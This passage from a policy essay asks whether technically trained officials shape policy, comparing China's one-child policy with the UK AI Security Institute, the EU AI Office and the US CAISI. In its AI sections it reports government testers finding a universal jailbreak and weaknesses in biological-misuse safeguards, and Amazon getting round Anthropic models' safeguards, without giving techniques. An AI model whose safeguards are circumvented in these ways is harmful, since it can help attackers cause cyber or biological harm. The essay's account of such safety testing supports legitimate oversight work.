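China's policy priorities may also have led to the engineers' promotion, rather than the other way around. MacroPolo attributes the return of technocrats to Xi's decision to put technological progress ahead of growth, which created a need for people who could carry it out. Similarly, a government might hire AI specialists because it already takes AI seriously, so a researcher who found stricter AI rules there should not attribute all of them to the specialists.

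Party control is another explanation. A ruling party that faces no competitive elections or independent courts can build a railway quickly whatever its leaders studied. Such a party can also override scientists. Yu finds that the party intervenes in science policy and research far more under Xi than it did in the 1990s and early 2000s, even though scientists have gained seats in the Politburo.

Other countries fit the thesis badly. Leonid Brezhnev, who led the Soviet Union from 1964 to 1982, trained as a metallurgical engineer and governed alongside many other engineers while the economy stagnated. Lee Kuan Yew, Singapore's first prime minister, was a lawyer whose government housed most of the population in public flats and penalised large families. China and the United States differ in so many ways that comparing them cannot isolate the effect of their leaders' degrees.

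The best example of useful expertise is Wan Gang, who worked in the car industry before becoming China's science minister in the 2000s. MacroPolo credits Wan with advancing the electric vehicle programme that led to today's industry, a task that closely matched Wan's experience. Many of the engineers promoted in 2022 took jobs that did not closely match their experience. By 2023 Li Ganjie, the nuclear engineer, was in charge of party personnel, and Ma Xingrui, the space engineer, was running Xinjiang, where the government has harshly repressed the Muslim population.

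### Engineers in the provinces

Provinces should offer a better comparison than the national leadership because there are 31 of them under one political system. MacroPolo assembled 30 years of data on provincial party secretaries and governors. Technocrats received nearly 88% of promotions from governor to party secretary in the first term of Jiang Zemin, Hu's predecessor, but 14% in Hu's last term. Under Xi, they received 17 of 30 such promotions between the 2017 party congress and April 2022. The share of these technocrats from newer industries such as aerospace and semiconductors rose from less than 20% before Xi to 62% under him.

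These data cover appointments and don't show how well the provinces did under these officials. MacroPolo's example from Hunan shows why the officials' effect would be hard to measure. Xu Dazhe, who had worked in aerospace for 32 years, became governor in 2016 and party secretary in 2020. He courted aerospace companies and required every member of the province's top party committee to oversee at least one supply chain in an emerging industry. But Hunan's aerospace industry might have grown under any governor, because the province already had a centre for aircraft engines and a university that had worked on China's satellite navigation system since 1995. The national government had also made Hunan a demonstration area for that system three years before Xu arrived.

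Regression discontinuity cannot solve this problem, because the party appoints provincial leaders and there are no close elections to compare. Researchers could instead use the frequent transfers of leaders between provinces. They could measure how a province's budget or regulations changed when an engineer replaced a non-engineer, and compare this with provinces where one non-engineer replaced another in the same year. The result would still be biased if the party sent engineers to provinces where it already expected technical industries to grow.

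### How a missile scientist modelled the population

The one-child policy is the best-documented case of engineers influencing a major Chinese policy. The state had controlled births long before engineers became involved. *Challenging Myths About China's One-Child Policy* (Whyte, Wang and Cai, 2015) describes the compulsory "later, longer, fewer" campaign of the 1970s, which required couples to marry later, wait at least four years between births, and stop at two children in cities or three in the countryside. Officials pressed women with unauthorised pregnancies to have abortions. The total fertility rate, the number of children an average woman would have at current birth rates, fell from almost six in 1970 to between 2.7 and 2.8 at the end of the decade.

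Deng's government wanted to raise annual output to $1,000 per person by 2000, a goal later reduced to $800, and to keep the population below 1.2 billion. The output goal depended on the population limit, because an economy that produced $800 per person for 1.2 billion people would produce only $640 per person for 1.5 billion, the population that the party warned of in an open letter in September 1980. *China's Population Policy in Historical Context* (White, 2016) gives these targets and describes how a group of leading scientists argued in 1979 that China could meet them only if most couples had one child.

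Song Jian, a missile scientist with a doctorate from Moscow, led the group. He specialised in cybernetics, the study of how systems control themselves through feedback. Palladium's *The Genealogy of Chinese Cybernetics* (2022) explains that in missile guidance, a controller receives measurements of speed and pitch, makes a correction, and then receives new measurements. The anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh, who researched China's population politics for two decades, describes how Song applied these methods to people. A Marketplace article (2010) based on her research reports that the formulas for missiles and population were "identical" and that only the inputs changed.

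A population model of this kind divides people by age. Each year the survivors move up one age group, and births fill the youngest:

*births* = *β* × (*w*₁₅*f*₁₅ + *w*₁₆*f*₁₆ + … + *w*₄₉*f*₄₉)

Here *w* is the number of women of each age, *f* is the share of a woman's childbearing that happens at that age, and *β* is the total fertility rate. The age structure corresponds to the missile's position and speed, and *β* to its steering. The modeller picks a target population and a date, then calculates the *β* that would reach it. Song's group decided that China's ideal population in about 2080 was 700 million or less, when the country already had almost a billion people. Reaching that target required a *β* close to one.

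A simplified calculation shows how much such forecasts depend on *β*, the number of births per woman. If a generation lasts 25 years and 2.1 births per woman replace it, each generation is *β*/2.1 times the size of the one before. Over a century, which is four generations, the population changes by a factor of (*β*/2.1)⁴. With three births per woman, a billion people become about 4.2 billion. The Taipei Times (2026) reports that Song and the economist Tian Xueyuan warned of a similar figure, 4.26 billion by 2080. With 2.75 births, roughly the actual rate in 1979, the result is 2.9 billion, more than a billion fewer than with three.

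The larger problem is that these calculations hold *β* constant for a hundred years. It had just fallen by half in ten.

### What the model left out

Song's group also lacked reliable data on the population it was modelling. But even with better data, the group would still have treated *β* as something the government could simply set, the way a controller sets the angle of a missile's fins. To change *β*, local officials had to stop families from having children they wanted.

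White describes the strong reasons rural families had to resist. Farms needed labour, and old people without children were usually the poorest in their village. Daughters normally joined their husbands' families, so parents relied on sons to support them. The equation made no distinction between boys and girls. Under a one-child limit, some families killed newborn girls, and later many used abortion to ensure they had a son.

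The government responded to resistance with force. In 1983, medical staff carried out 14.4 million abortions, 20.7 million sterilisations and 17.8 million insertions of intrauterine devices. Whyte and colleagues show that fertility nevertheless rose again after an initial drop in 1980 and then fluctuated for most of the decade. One reason was that a new marriage law made it easier to marry young, and the average age at first marriage fell by about two years. Officials had concentrated so heavily on limiting births per couple that they neglected how many couples were marrying.

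In 1984, after years of violence, the government let most rural couples whose first child was a girl have a second child. A control engineer might call this feedback, although the overall target did not change.

A milder policy could have met the official goal. Whyte (2015), in *The True History of China's Disastrous One-Child Policy*, cites a study published soon after the policy began, which found that a two-child limit with a minimum marriage age of 25 would have kept the population below 1.2 billion in 2000. The researchers used the same sort of demographic arithmetic as Song but chose a different target and thought different options worth testing.

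### Why Song's numbers won

Song's opponents included the demographer Liang Zhongtang, who argued in key meetings that many rural families would find it unthinkable to have only one child. Liang had taught himself demography and never attended college (Marketplace, 2010). Song had access to computers, which few Chinese population researchers had, and the support of Qian Xuesen, the founder of China's missile programme and a trusted adviser to Mao.

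The two men's fields also had very different standing. Missile scientists had protection and resources even during the Cultural Revolution, while the party had usually marginalised social scientists and at times despised them. After Mao's death, leaders wanted to base decisions on science, and they most trusted the kind that had given China nuclear weapons and satellites. Greenhalgh argues in *Missile Science, Population Science* (2005) that Song used the resources and self-confidence of defence science to persuade the leaders that a one-child limit was "the only way out".

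This resembles technocratic capture more than regulatory capture, because no industry stood to profit and a small expert group defined both the problem and its solution. People with other knowledge could not get a proper hearing. Greenhalgh's book *Just One Child* even argues, in its publisher's words, that aerospace engineers "hijacked" the making of population policy.

Greenhalgh traces Song's ideas to *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 report to the Club of Rome that used computer models to warn of global collapse. In this account, Song met members of the club at a European congress, but the blog post *Pixie Dust and Overpopulation* found that the congress proceedings list no members as speakers and no presentation devoted to population growth. This casts doubt on how Song came across the ideas more than on whether he used them, since Whyte and colleagues also conclude that the 1972 report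 influenced his group.

### Whether the leaders had already decided

Whyte and colleagues give Song a smaller role. They note that the leadership was already considering a one-child limit in 1978, before his projections appeared, because it was searching for any way to raise growth per person. Song's projections then provided a scientific-sounding justification. The party had raised the idea even earlier, in a 1973 campaign with the slogan "one is not few" (Library of Congress, 2013). The constitution made population control a state duty in March 1978.

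The Taipei Times reports a sequence of events that fits parts of both accounts. Vice Premier Chen Muhua proposed the policy in 1979 with top leaders' support, but they did not decide to carry it out until 1980, after hearing Song and Tian's projections. White also believes the scientists persuaded Deng. Whyte and colleagues acknowledge that the record of how the leaders reached their decision is still unclear.

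The evidence best supports the view that Song's influence was limited. China already had strict birth control before his projections and would almost certainly have kept it without them. The projections may have changed the choice between one child and two, and how willing leaders were to make exceptions, which made an enormous difference to the people affected. A technical adviser is most likely to influence an AI rule in the same way, with politicians deciding that they want a limit and then asking an expert where to set it.

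### Leaders who could not check the model

Very few of the officials who adopted the one-child policy in 1980 were engineers, although Wang treats the policy as the work of an engineering state. China had barely begun to recruit engineers into its leadership, and technocrats made up only 2% of the Central Committee in 1982. The policy is better evidence about generalist leaders who relied on engineers than about engineers in office.

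This history can support arguments both for and against technical training. An official who knew some demography could have asked what would happen if fertility kept falling, and could have seen how much the answer mattered without knowing any missile science. Someone also needed to ask where the figure of 700 million came from, which is a question about values that a lawyer or a farmer could have asked as easily as an engineer.

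The engineers who later ran China did not correct the mistake. Technocrats dominated the government when fertility fell below the replacement level in the early 1990s, but they kept the one-child policy. The party announced its end only in October 2015, when few technocrats were left in the Politburo. From around the end of the 1980s, local officials who missed their birth targets could lose promotion whatever else they had achieved. This suggests that technical training is a weak protection against a bad model once careers depend on it. It does not show that engineers were worse judges, since non-engineers had also kept the policy for years.

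Official estimates of the policy's success repeated Song's error. The government claimed the policy had prevented 400 million births. According to Whyte and colleagues, that figure came from a study that drew a straight line through China's birth rates in 1950 and 1970 and extended it to 1998. The line implied 28 births per thousand people in 1998. In 16 countries that had similar birth rates in 1970 but no compulsory limits, the average had dropped to 22 by 1998.

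Demographers still argue about the one-child policy's effect. Science's *Analysis of China's one-child policy sparks uproar* (2017) reports that the demographer Daniel Goodkind defends a much larger estimate than Whyte's co-authors accept. Goodkind's projections assume that without the policy, fertility would have risen from 2.8 to 4.0 in a single year because the government had made it easier to marry young. The dispute is again about what people would have done if left alone, which mathematical skill cannot settle.

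The government has since been unable to raise fertility as it once lowered it. Births rose to 18.5 million in 2016, after the one-child limit ended, but fell to 15.2 million by 2018. The China Leadership Monitor reports that the birth rate in 2025 was less than half that of 2016, despite a series of incentives.

Officials who write AI rules also depend on forecasts from small groups of specialists with far more computing power and prestige than their critics. Song was a very good engineer who knew little about families, and a machine-learning researcher who predicts how AI will affect employment or elections may also be working outside their expertise. The Chinese government could at least count births every year to see whether its policy was working. Most AI rules have no such measure, so a mistaken forecast could survive even longer.

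## Technical hiring in the British and European AI bodies

Few of the Chinese leaders who heard Song's population projections could check them. Some governments now employ AI specialists so that ministers don't have to rely on a developer's account of its own models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, has many such specialists but no legal power over AI companies. The European Commission's AI Office does have legal power over them, but probably has fewer people who can test a model. Comparing the two gives a rough idea of what such a body can achieve when it lacks legal power or has fewer experts.

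### Hiring outside the usual rules

British civil service jobs normally go to whoever wins a fair and open competition. In 2024, AISI told the Civil Service Commission, which enforces this rule, that it needed another way to recruit. The Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) explains that AISI had to set up its team quickly, that the rest of government did not have the skills it needed, and that the people it wanted were used to starting work about a week after applying.

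The law lets the Civil Service Commission exempt an appointment from open competition if the needs of the civil service justify it. The Commission must approve some exemptions individually, including those for very senior posts and for fixed terms of more than two years, according to its *Exceptions Forms*. It tried out "class approvals" with AISI, which cover a type of job instead of a named person. AISI could hire a small number of people on set conditions, such as holding both technical and behavioural interviews, and had to report how it used the exemption. The Commission was satisfied with the reports, let AISI's parent department make more exempt appointments, and later offered class approvals to other organisations.

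DSIT wrote in *Appointments by exception since 4 July 2024* (2024), a response to a request for information, that many of its recent exempt appointments were technical staff for AISI, some on short contracts. The Civil Service Commission publishes details of class appointments every six months, but its *Class Bulk Appointees April September 2025* (2025) leaves out anyone whose name is confidential, so outsiders can't use these lists to count everyone AISI hired this way.

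The AI Security Institute (AISI) selects technical staff much as a technology company does. According to its *Careers* page, applicants send a CV and a short statement, take one or two skills assessments, such as a coding test, and have two to four interviews. AISI can hire people of almost any nationality for these jobs and sponsor their visas, while its other staff must meet the civil service's nationality rules. Security vetting excludes some candidates. The ordinary clearances usually require at least two years of recent residence in the UK, and the highest usually requires ten.

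AISI therefore gets its expertise by hiring people who already have it, though keeping them is harder. Short appointments discourage learning in Gailmard and Patty's model, but this matters less when staff arrive as experts.

### Staff, pay and turnover

The AI Security Institute says it has over 100 technical staff, including senior people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Another of its web pages, which carries news from February 2026, still gives the number as over 30. The lower figure is probably out of date.

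AISI pays technical staff more than their civil service grade would normally allow by adding a "technical talent allowance" to their base salary. Its job adverts in 2025 offered total pay of about £65,000 to £145,000. At the top of that range, the base salary was about £69,000. AISI contributes 28.97% of base salary to pensions, which is about £20,000 a year at that level, compared with about £42,000 if the allowance counted too.

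The AI Security Institute's *Director AISI* advert offered £100,000 to £162,500 for running the organisation, so a senior researcher can earn more than a newly appointed director. Leading AI companies can still pay much more than either salary.

The British government announced £100 million for AISI's forerunner, a taskforce on advanced AI, in April 2023. Stan (2026), in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*, reports that Bloomberg describes AISI as the best-funded government body that regularly tests the most advanced models.

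Several leaders of the AI Security Institute changed jobs in 2026. In the middle of the year, the institute listed Adam Beaumont, formerly of the intelligence agency GCHQ, as interim director and Geoffrey Irving as chief scientist. By September, Henry de Zoete was director. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, who had led a team at OpenAI, became vice-chair that month, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). In October, Irving gave evidence to members of Parliament as co-founder and chief scientist of an organisation called Resolution. The witness list in the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026) also includes de Zoete.

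These moves don't show how quickly the other staff leave. But a body that depends on a few well-known researchers can lose much of its standing with companies when one of them leaves.

### Tests that reached ministers and companies

AISI tests AI models, reports on trends in what they can do, and carries out and funds research. It evaluated 16 models in its first year, when it was called the AI Safety Institute. By February 2026, its Alignment Project, which pays outside researchers to study how to make AI systems behave as intended, had £27 million from AISI and its partners and was funding 60 projects. This work shows that the staff are productive, but they influence policy only if someone with authority acts differently because of it.

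The clearest case is from April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. AISI tested it and found it much better at cyberattacks than any model it had assessed before. About a week after the announcement, two ministers relied on this finding in an open letter to business leaders, *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026). They asked company boards to discuss cyber risk at their next meeting, get a basic security certificate and sign up for the government's free warning service.

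The test seems to have influenced when ministers wrote and how urgently, but it had little effect on what they recommended. Kendall and Jarvis told businesses to take the same precautions they would against ordinary cyberattacks, and the cybersecurity bill they mentioned was already before Parliament. They might have written a similar letter without AISI, because Anthropic had announced the model and OpenAI had just expanded a cybersecurity programme.

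AISI gave ministers an independent check on companies' claims about their own AI systems. A developer could have reasons to exaggerate its system's power or play down the danger, so in Crawford and Sobel's model a minister has to discount what it says. A government tester is easier to believe because it has no product to sell.

The letter also shows how a technical result can lose precision when ministers report it to the public. The ministers wrote that AISI thought "frontier model capabilities are doubling every 4 months", compared with every eight months before. The new rate implies an eightfold increase in a year, up from slightly less than threefold. But the ministers did not explain what was doubling. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, AISI had measured the length of the cyber tasks that models could complete, judged by how long a human expert would need. A model that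 can handle tasks twice as long is not necessarily twice as dangerous. A technically trained minister might have asked what was being measured, though the advice to businesses would probably have been the same.

Companies have also changed their products because of AISI's tests. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that British and American government testers had found a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets round a model's safeguards on many kinds of request. Anthropic restructured the safeguards as a result. OpenAI said the same month that AISI had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its protections against biological misuse, and that these had led to engineering fixes and better-trained filters.

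These are the best examples of technical skill making a direct difference, since a generalist official could not have found the weaknesses. But the companies chose what to fix and publish, so nobody outside knows how often they ignored AISI's findings. The companies also had their own reasons to fix jailbreaks, because a jailbreak can embarrass a company and help its customers do harm. Advice to delay a profitable product would be a much harder test of AISI's influence.

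In September 2026, a government spokesperson said AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. The spokesperson did not mention any changes OpenAI made as a result. AISI also has direct access to the prime minister. It wrote to him on 29 November 2026, and his office published the letter the next day on a page titled AI Security Institute (2026). This access makes influence possible, but it does not show that AISI affected any decision.

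### Access that depends on others

AISI can test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees, which was a problem from the start. In 2024, a committee of MPs found that AISI had been unable to test some developers' models before release, although companies had promised access at a summit in November 2023 (Rowe, *MPs on AI*).

Access to models became a problem again in September 2026, when Anthropic did not give AISI its new Mythos 5.1 model. This was the first time the institute had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model, according to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026). About two weeks later, Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. An American official said that the developers were "American companies" and that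 the government wanted to secure US systems first, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026).

On 12 October the British government announced that AISI would keep its early access. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, had reportedly lobbied for this, and said the UK had worked closely with the US. When asked whether the arrangement would last, he said a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", Stan reports.

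AISI's staff were just as skilled in September as in October, but their access to models changed because of decisions in Washington and negotiations between governments. Their reputation may have helped Narayan's case, since a company gains more from a test by people who can find real faults. But it might not have been enough without a minister willing to argue for access.

Even when AISI has access to a model, it cannot block its release. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) notes that AISI is not a regulator, and that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when AISI's safety assessment differs from a company's. The committee lists ten gaps in the UK's arrangements, including the lack of legal powers to access models, verify companies' safety claims and halt a model's deployment. If AISI concluded that a new model was too dangerous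 to release, it could tell the developer and ministers, but ministers would have no specific power to stop the release.

The government has considered changing this. According to the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*, press reports some years ago described a planned bill that would make companies' voluntary safety commitments binding and give AISI more independence from ministers. When asked in October 2025 whether AISI would get binding powers, a government peer said that existing regulators should regulate most AI systems where people use them (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). A year later, Narayan (2026) told MPs that the government was still considering the "full range of potential interventions". As of November 2026, the UK had no law specifically on the safety of the most advanced models.

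The UK has therefore had expert staff at the centre of government for three years without passing such a law. This is evidence that hiring experts does not by itself lead to regulation. Ministers may have ignored the experts, or the experts may have advised them to wait. Outsiders can't tell which, because officials' advice to ministers is usually confidential.

Parliament has also found it hard to question the experts. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting* (Byrne, 2026), the committee's chair complained to AISI's director that AISI had left a meeting request unconfirmed for almost two months, then offered a date when MPs would be away. The director did give evidence in October. AISI has direct access to the prime minister's office, and elected critics can't check its advice if they rarely meet its staff, though one late reply doesn't amount to technocratic capture.

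### The European AI Office

The AI Office's specialists work within the European Commission, which has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, such as the ones behind chatbots, since August 2026. The Commission can demand documents from a developer, evaluate a model itself or appoint outside experts to do so. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. A developer that refuses can face a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

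When the Commission set out the AI Office's structure in May 2024, it planned for more than 140 staff in five units. One unit deals with AI safety and another with regulation and compliance. The other three work on research and robotics, innovation policy, and uses of AI that benefit society, so much of the office promotes AI instead of regulating it. An even split would give the safety unit about 28 people, roughly a quarter as many as AISI's technical staff. The total counted planned posts, including those for lawyers, economists and administrative assistants, so it doesn't measure how many people the office had who could test models.

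The Commission has less freedom than AISI over whom it hires and what it pays. In 2024 it advertised for technology specialists on temporary contracts. EU rules normally require such staff to be citizens of a member state, which excludes most of the British and American researchers whom AISI can recruit. Pay depends mainly on grade and experience, and the Commission has no equivalent of AISI's technical talent allowance, although its staff pay an EU tax instead of national income tax.

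The AI Act supplements the AI Office's staff with a scientific panel of up to 60 experts. The panel advises the Office and can send it a formal alert about a model that may pose a serious risk, which can lead the Commission to investigate. Members must be independent of AI developers. This rule protects against the conflicts of interest that can arise when an agency hires from the companies it oversees, but it excludes many of the people with the most recent experience of building large models. Panel members also have other jobs, so they can't replace full-time staff who know a company's systems well.

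There is not yet enough evidence to judge how staffing has affected the use of these powers. The Commission has held them for only four months, and developers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply. Slow enforcement would not by itself prove a lack of experts. Under the EU's law on online platforms, the Commission opened its first formal case, against the social network X, in December 2023 and took almost two years to issue a fine. Better evidence of a lack of experts would be a case that stalled because nobody could interpret a developer's test results, or one that failed in court because of a technical mistake.

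Too little technical expertise could also weaken enforcement without causing any visible delay. If officials can't tell a careful safety report from a poor one, the Commission could accept a poor report on time and close the file, so a developer would have little reason to fear even a €600 million fine. New York City's staff similarly missed most of the problems under the city's hiring law.

### Expertise compared with legal power

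| | AISI | AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| Technical staff | More than 100 | Part of a planned total of about 140 staff |
| Nationality of technical staff | Almost any | Normally EU citizens |
| Testing before release | If the developer agrees | The law does not require approval before release |
| Response to a dangerous model | Warn the developer and ministers | The Commission can restrict or withdraw it |
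| Penalty for refusing to cooperate | None | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |

Suppose a developer is about to release a model that gives detailed help with making a biological weapon. AISI is more likely than the European Commission to find out first, because companies often let it test models before release, and it can explain the fault in enough detail for engineers to fix. That may be enough if the developer wants to fix it. If the developer denies the danger and releases the model anyway, AISI can do little more, while the Commission could order the developer to withdraw it. But the Commission would need evidence that could survive a court challenge, and producing that evidence takes the kind of skill AISI has.

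So far AISI has more to show for its work, since ministers and at least two companies have acted on its findings. This does not mean that expertise is more valuable than legal power, because AISI began three years before the Commission could enforce the rules for general-purpose models and has had an easier task. Companies have less reason to resist a body that helps them find faults for free than one that can fine them.

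The two bodies also affect each other. When Anthropic rebuilt its safeguards after a British and American test, its European customers benefited too. A developer might also be more willing to cooperate with AISI because it expects European regulators to ask similar questions later. Crediting each result to one body in a comparison would miss both effects.

The comparison also cannot show whether technically trained officials write better rules. AISI's specialists advise a government that has not passed a law on advanced AI, and the AI Office enforces an Act that EU legislators had largely agreed before the office existed. There are only two bodies, and they differ in age, task and political setting, so nobody can separate the effect of their staff's training from other influences.

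A change within either body would be more informative. If Parliament gave AISI the power to demand access to models and halt their release, researchers could compare what companies did before and after, with much the same staff doing the testing. If the Commission doubled the AI Office's technical staff under the same law, researchers could see whether the office found more faults in developers' reports and whether courts upheld its decisions.

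## Technical staff and political authority in the United States

In parliamentary systems such as Britain's, civil servants do much of the work of developing policy. The US Congress has to do more of this work itself, so its members and their staff need their own source of technical advice. Congress had an office that provided such advice until 1995. The executive branch has had a centre of AI specialists since 2023, but the centre lost two directors in about three months in 2026. That year, people from finance, law and politics made the government's largest decisions about AI.

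### Advice for Congress

Congress set up the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972. Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* describes how it worked. Congressional committee heads requested studies, and a politically balanced board of a dozen legislators approved the finished reports. The requesting committee received the full report, and every member of Congress could read a summary. Some reports were quick responses to a new question, while others took much longer and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. The office produced about 750 reports in 23 years.

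Republicans led by Newt Gingrich closed the office, despite its balanced board, as part of a drive for smaller government. At the time it cost $22 million a year, or about $45 million in today's money. Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic together spent slightly more than that on lobbying in 2025, though not all of it concerned AI. Zach Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, estimates that an equivalent office would now cost closer to $100 million. He adds that it would have to suit a Congress in which committees matter less than they did in the 1990s.

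In 2019 the Government Accountability Office (GAO) created a science and technology team to take over the old office's mission. The team has grown from 49 people to more than 100. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, another think tank, calls it "better than nothing" but not a full replacement.

Fellowships also supply some technical expertise. TechCongress places technologists in the offices of members of Congress, and the Horizon Fellowship places people in both Congress and federal agencies. The Foundation for American Innovation trains existing staff. Its economist Samuel Hammond says they often arrive with no more guidance than "my boss wants to do something on AI". Critics say fellowships too often have links to the technology industry. Kosar thinks they do more good than harm, but asks why Congress relies on outsiders to pay for expertise it could hire itself.

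There is little evidence that any of these arrangements changed bills. The number of reports does not show whether legislators used them. Comparing laws from before and after 1995 would not settle the question, because control of Congress passed from Democrats to Republicans that year. Germany's parliament kept its equivalent office, which published a study of generative AI six months after ChatGPT appeared, earlier than most. The office worked quickly, but its study may not have improved German law.

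No study appears to have examined whether fellows changed the AI bills of the offices they joined. Any such study would face a selection effect, since an office that asks for a technologist probably cares about technology already. A fellow may also do the most good by talking a legislator out of a bad bill, which the record would not show. The closest evidence is the trial by Crowley and colleagues, in which contact with researchers led congressional offices to introduce more bills containing research language, though the bills were not necessarily better.

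### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISSI

The Commerce Department created the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, under President Biden. The institute is part of the department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because President Trump prefers the term "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence".

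When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the centre's 2025 name, he said innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards" (Mitchell, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, 2026). People in Washington expected the centre to turn from safety to speeding up AI development. But it continued to test models, and in May 2026 it expanded its testing agreements with companies (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026).

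CAISI is small, but Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that many people think it has some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, once led OpenAI's work on alignment. Transformer identifies CAISI's weakness as the lack of any legal requirement for companies or other federal agencies to act on what its staff find.

**Collin Burns.** In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Burns, who had researched AI at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run the centre, but he lasted only four days. According to MeriTalk, the Washington Post reported that the White House had him removed after realising that he had worked for Anthropic. The government was then in a dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its models without restrictions. The Commerce Department told Mitchell that Burns was still completing the hiring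 process when it decided on someone else. The accounts disagree about whether Burns had started work, but neither gives his conduct in the job as the reason he lost it.

Chris Fall, who replaced Burns, had led the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. He resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official told Axios that the appointment had always been temporary and that the department expected to name a successor within weeks. By early November it had not named one, and Arvind Raman, the director of NIST and a former dean of engineering, was running the centre as well as NIST. Raman and Fall both had technical training, but they came from running research institutions. Of the three, only Burns had recently worked on advanced AI models.

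The centre's budget is also small. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts it at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what Britain's AISI receives. Transformer puts it at about $15 million for 2026 and AISI's funding at almost six times as much. Its figure for the centre is higher because it includes half of a $10 million government loan spread over two years. Both comparisons imply a British budget of between $80 million and $90 million. AISI also has more than three times as many staff as the centre.

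This difference may be visible in the results. American testers shared the credit for finding the jailbreak that Anthropic fixed in 2025. But the safety documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published for their main new models in mid-2026 listed several weaknesses found by AISI and none found by CAISI. CAISI may have had too few people to find as many, or it may have reported its findings privately.

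### The halt to published evaluations

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI that let companies voluntarily give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release. *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), a letter published by Senator Ted Budd's office, says the order told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities. The NSA's director would decide when to share the results with developers and researchers. Some officials thought this gave a new group the job that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) was already doing. Ars Technica's *Trump plan to test AI models has a problem* (2026) adds that cuts by the Department of Government Efficiency had gutted the security teams the plan needed.

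About a week later, the administration told CAISSI to stop publishing its model evaluations while agencies carried out the order. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was one of the officials who gave the instruction, and CAISSI was to continue testing models internally, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report. The reported reason was concern that people could use advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. That concern was reasonable, because publishing exactly how a model's safeguards fail could help an attacker, but it is a stronger reason to remove dangerous details from a report than to withhold the whole report.

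The halt was partial. On 17 July, CAISI (2026) released an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. It found that the model's general abilities matched those of an American model released about six months earlier, and that its safeguards allowed it to help develop cyberattacks. NIST also lists a later assessment of GLM-5.3, a joint evaluation with AISI, and new draft guidance on testing. The publications that continued mostly concern Chinese models or general methods, so the public has mainly lost information about how American models perform. The assessments of Chinese models also became narrower. Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat, complained in August that CAISI no longer published findings on propaganda and censorship in these models, according to *Khanna Raises Alarm Over Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats,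 2026).

Budd, a Republican, had already asked the White House to let CAISI publish again. The complaints from both parties are evidence that legislators valued the reports. They also show that Congress has little control over an agency's expertise when the president's staff can decide what the agency publishes.

### The June export controls

The halt came days before the government forced Anthropic to disable two new models, Mythos and its publicly available version, Fable. In *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive*, Sy and Hudgins call this step unprecedented.

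Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, had found a way around the models' safeguards and warned the administration. According to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent heard about it first. On 12 June, at Trump's direction, Lutnick called Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to say that a letter imposing export controls would follow. The controls barred foreigners from using Fable. After reading the letter, Amodei told Lutnick that Anthropic would have to take the models offline, and Lutnick replied that this was the aim.

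CAISI's staff knew about the problem. Fall had reportedly been briefed on what the model could do, and his office seems to have tested it days before it went offline, but Transformer concludes that the tests had little influence on the decision. The officials Politico named as participants in the first discussions came from the White House, the Treasury and other parts of the Commerce Department. Fall began technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials the following Monday, after Lutnick had sent the letter.

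Technical staff had more influence on how the controls ended. Anthropic sent engineers to Washington to show that it had solved the problem. CAISSI and the NSA said the changes were not good enough, so Anthropic made more. The heads of several agencies then approved the changes, and the models returned on 1 July. This account comes from an unnamed US official, who had a reason to make the process look rigorous. If it is accurate, specialists helped set the conditions for lifting controls that politicians had decided to impose.

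Greater AI expertise among the people who made the first decision could have changed it. Cybersecurity experts later wrote to the administration that other leading models had the same flaw. A specialist would probably have asked at the start whether they did, because blocking one company's models does little good if attackers can use a competitor's. CAISI was well placed to answer, since it also tested models from other American developers, but there is no public record of whether anyone asked. The administration could reply that the same flaw is more dangerous in a model that is better at hacking, which would be a reason to act against Anthropic first. Officials would still have had to make a political judgement about how much danger justified the controls, which affected trade and relations with allies as well as security.

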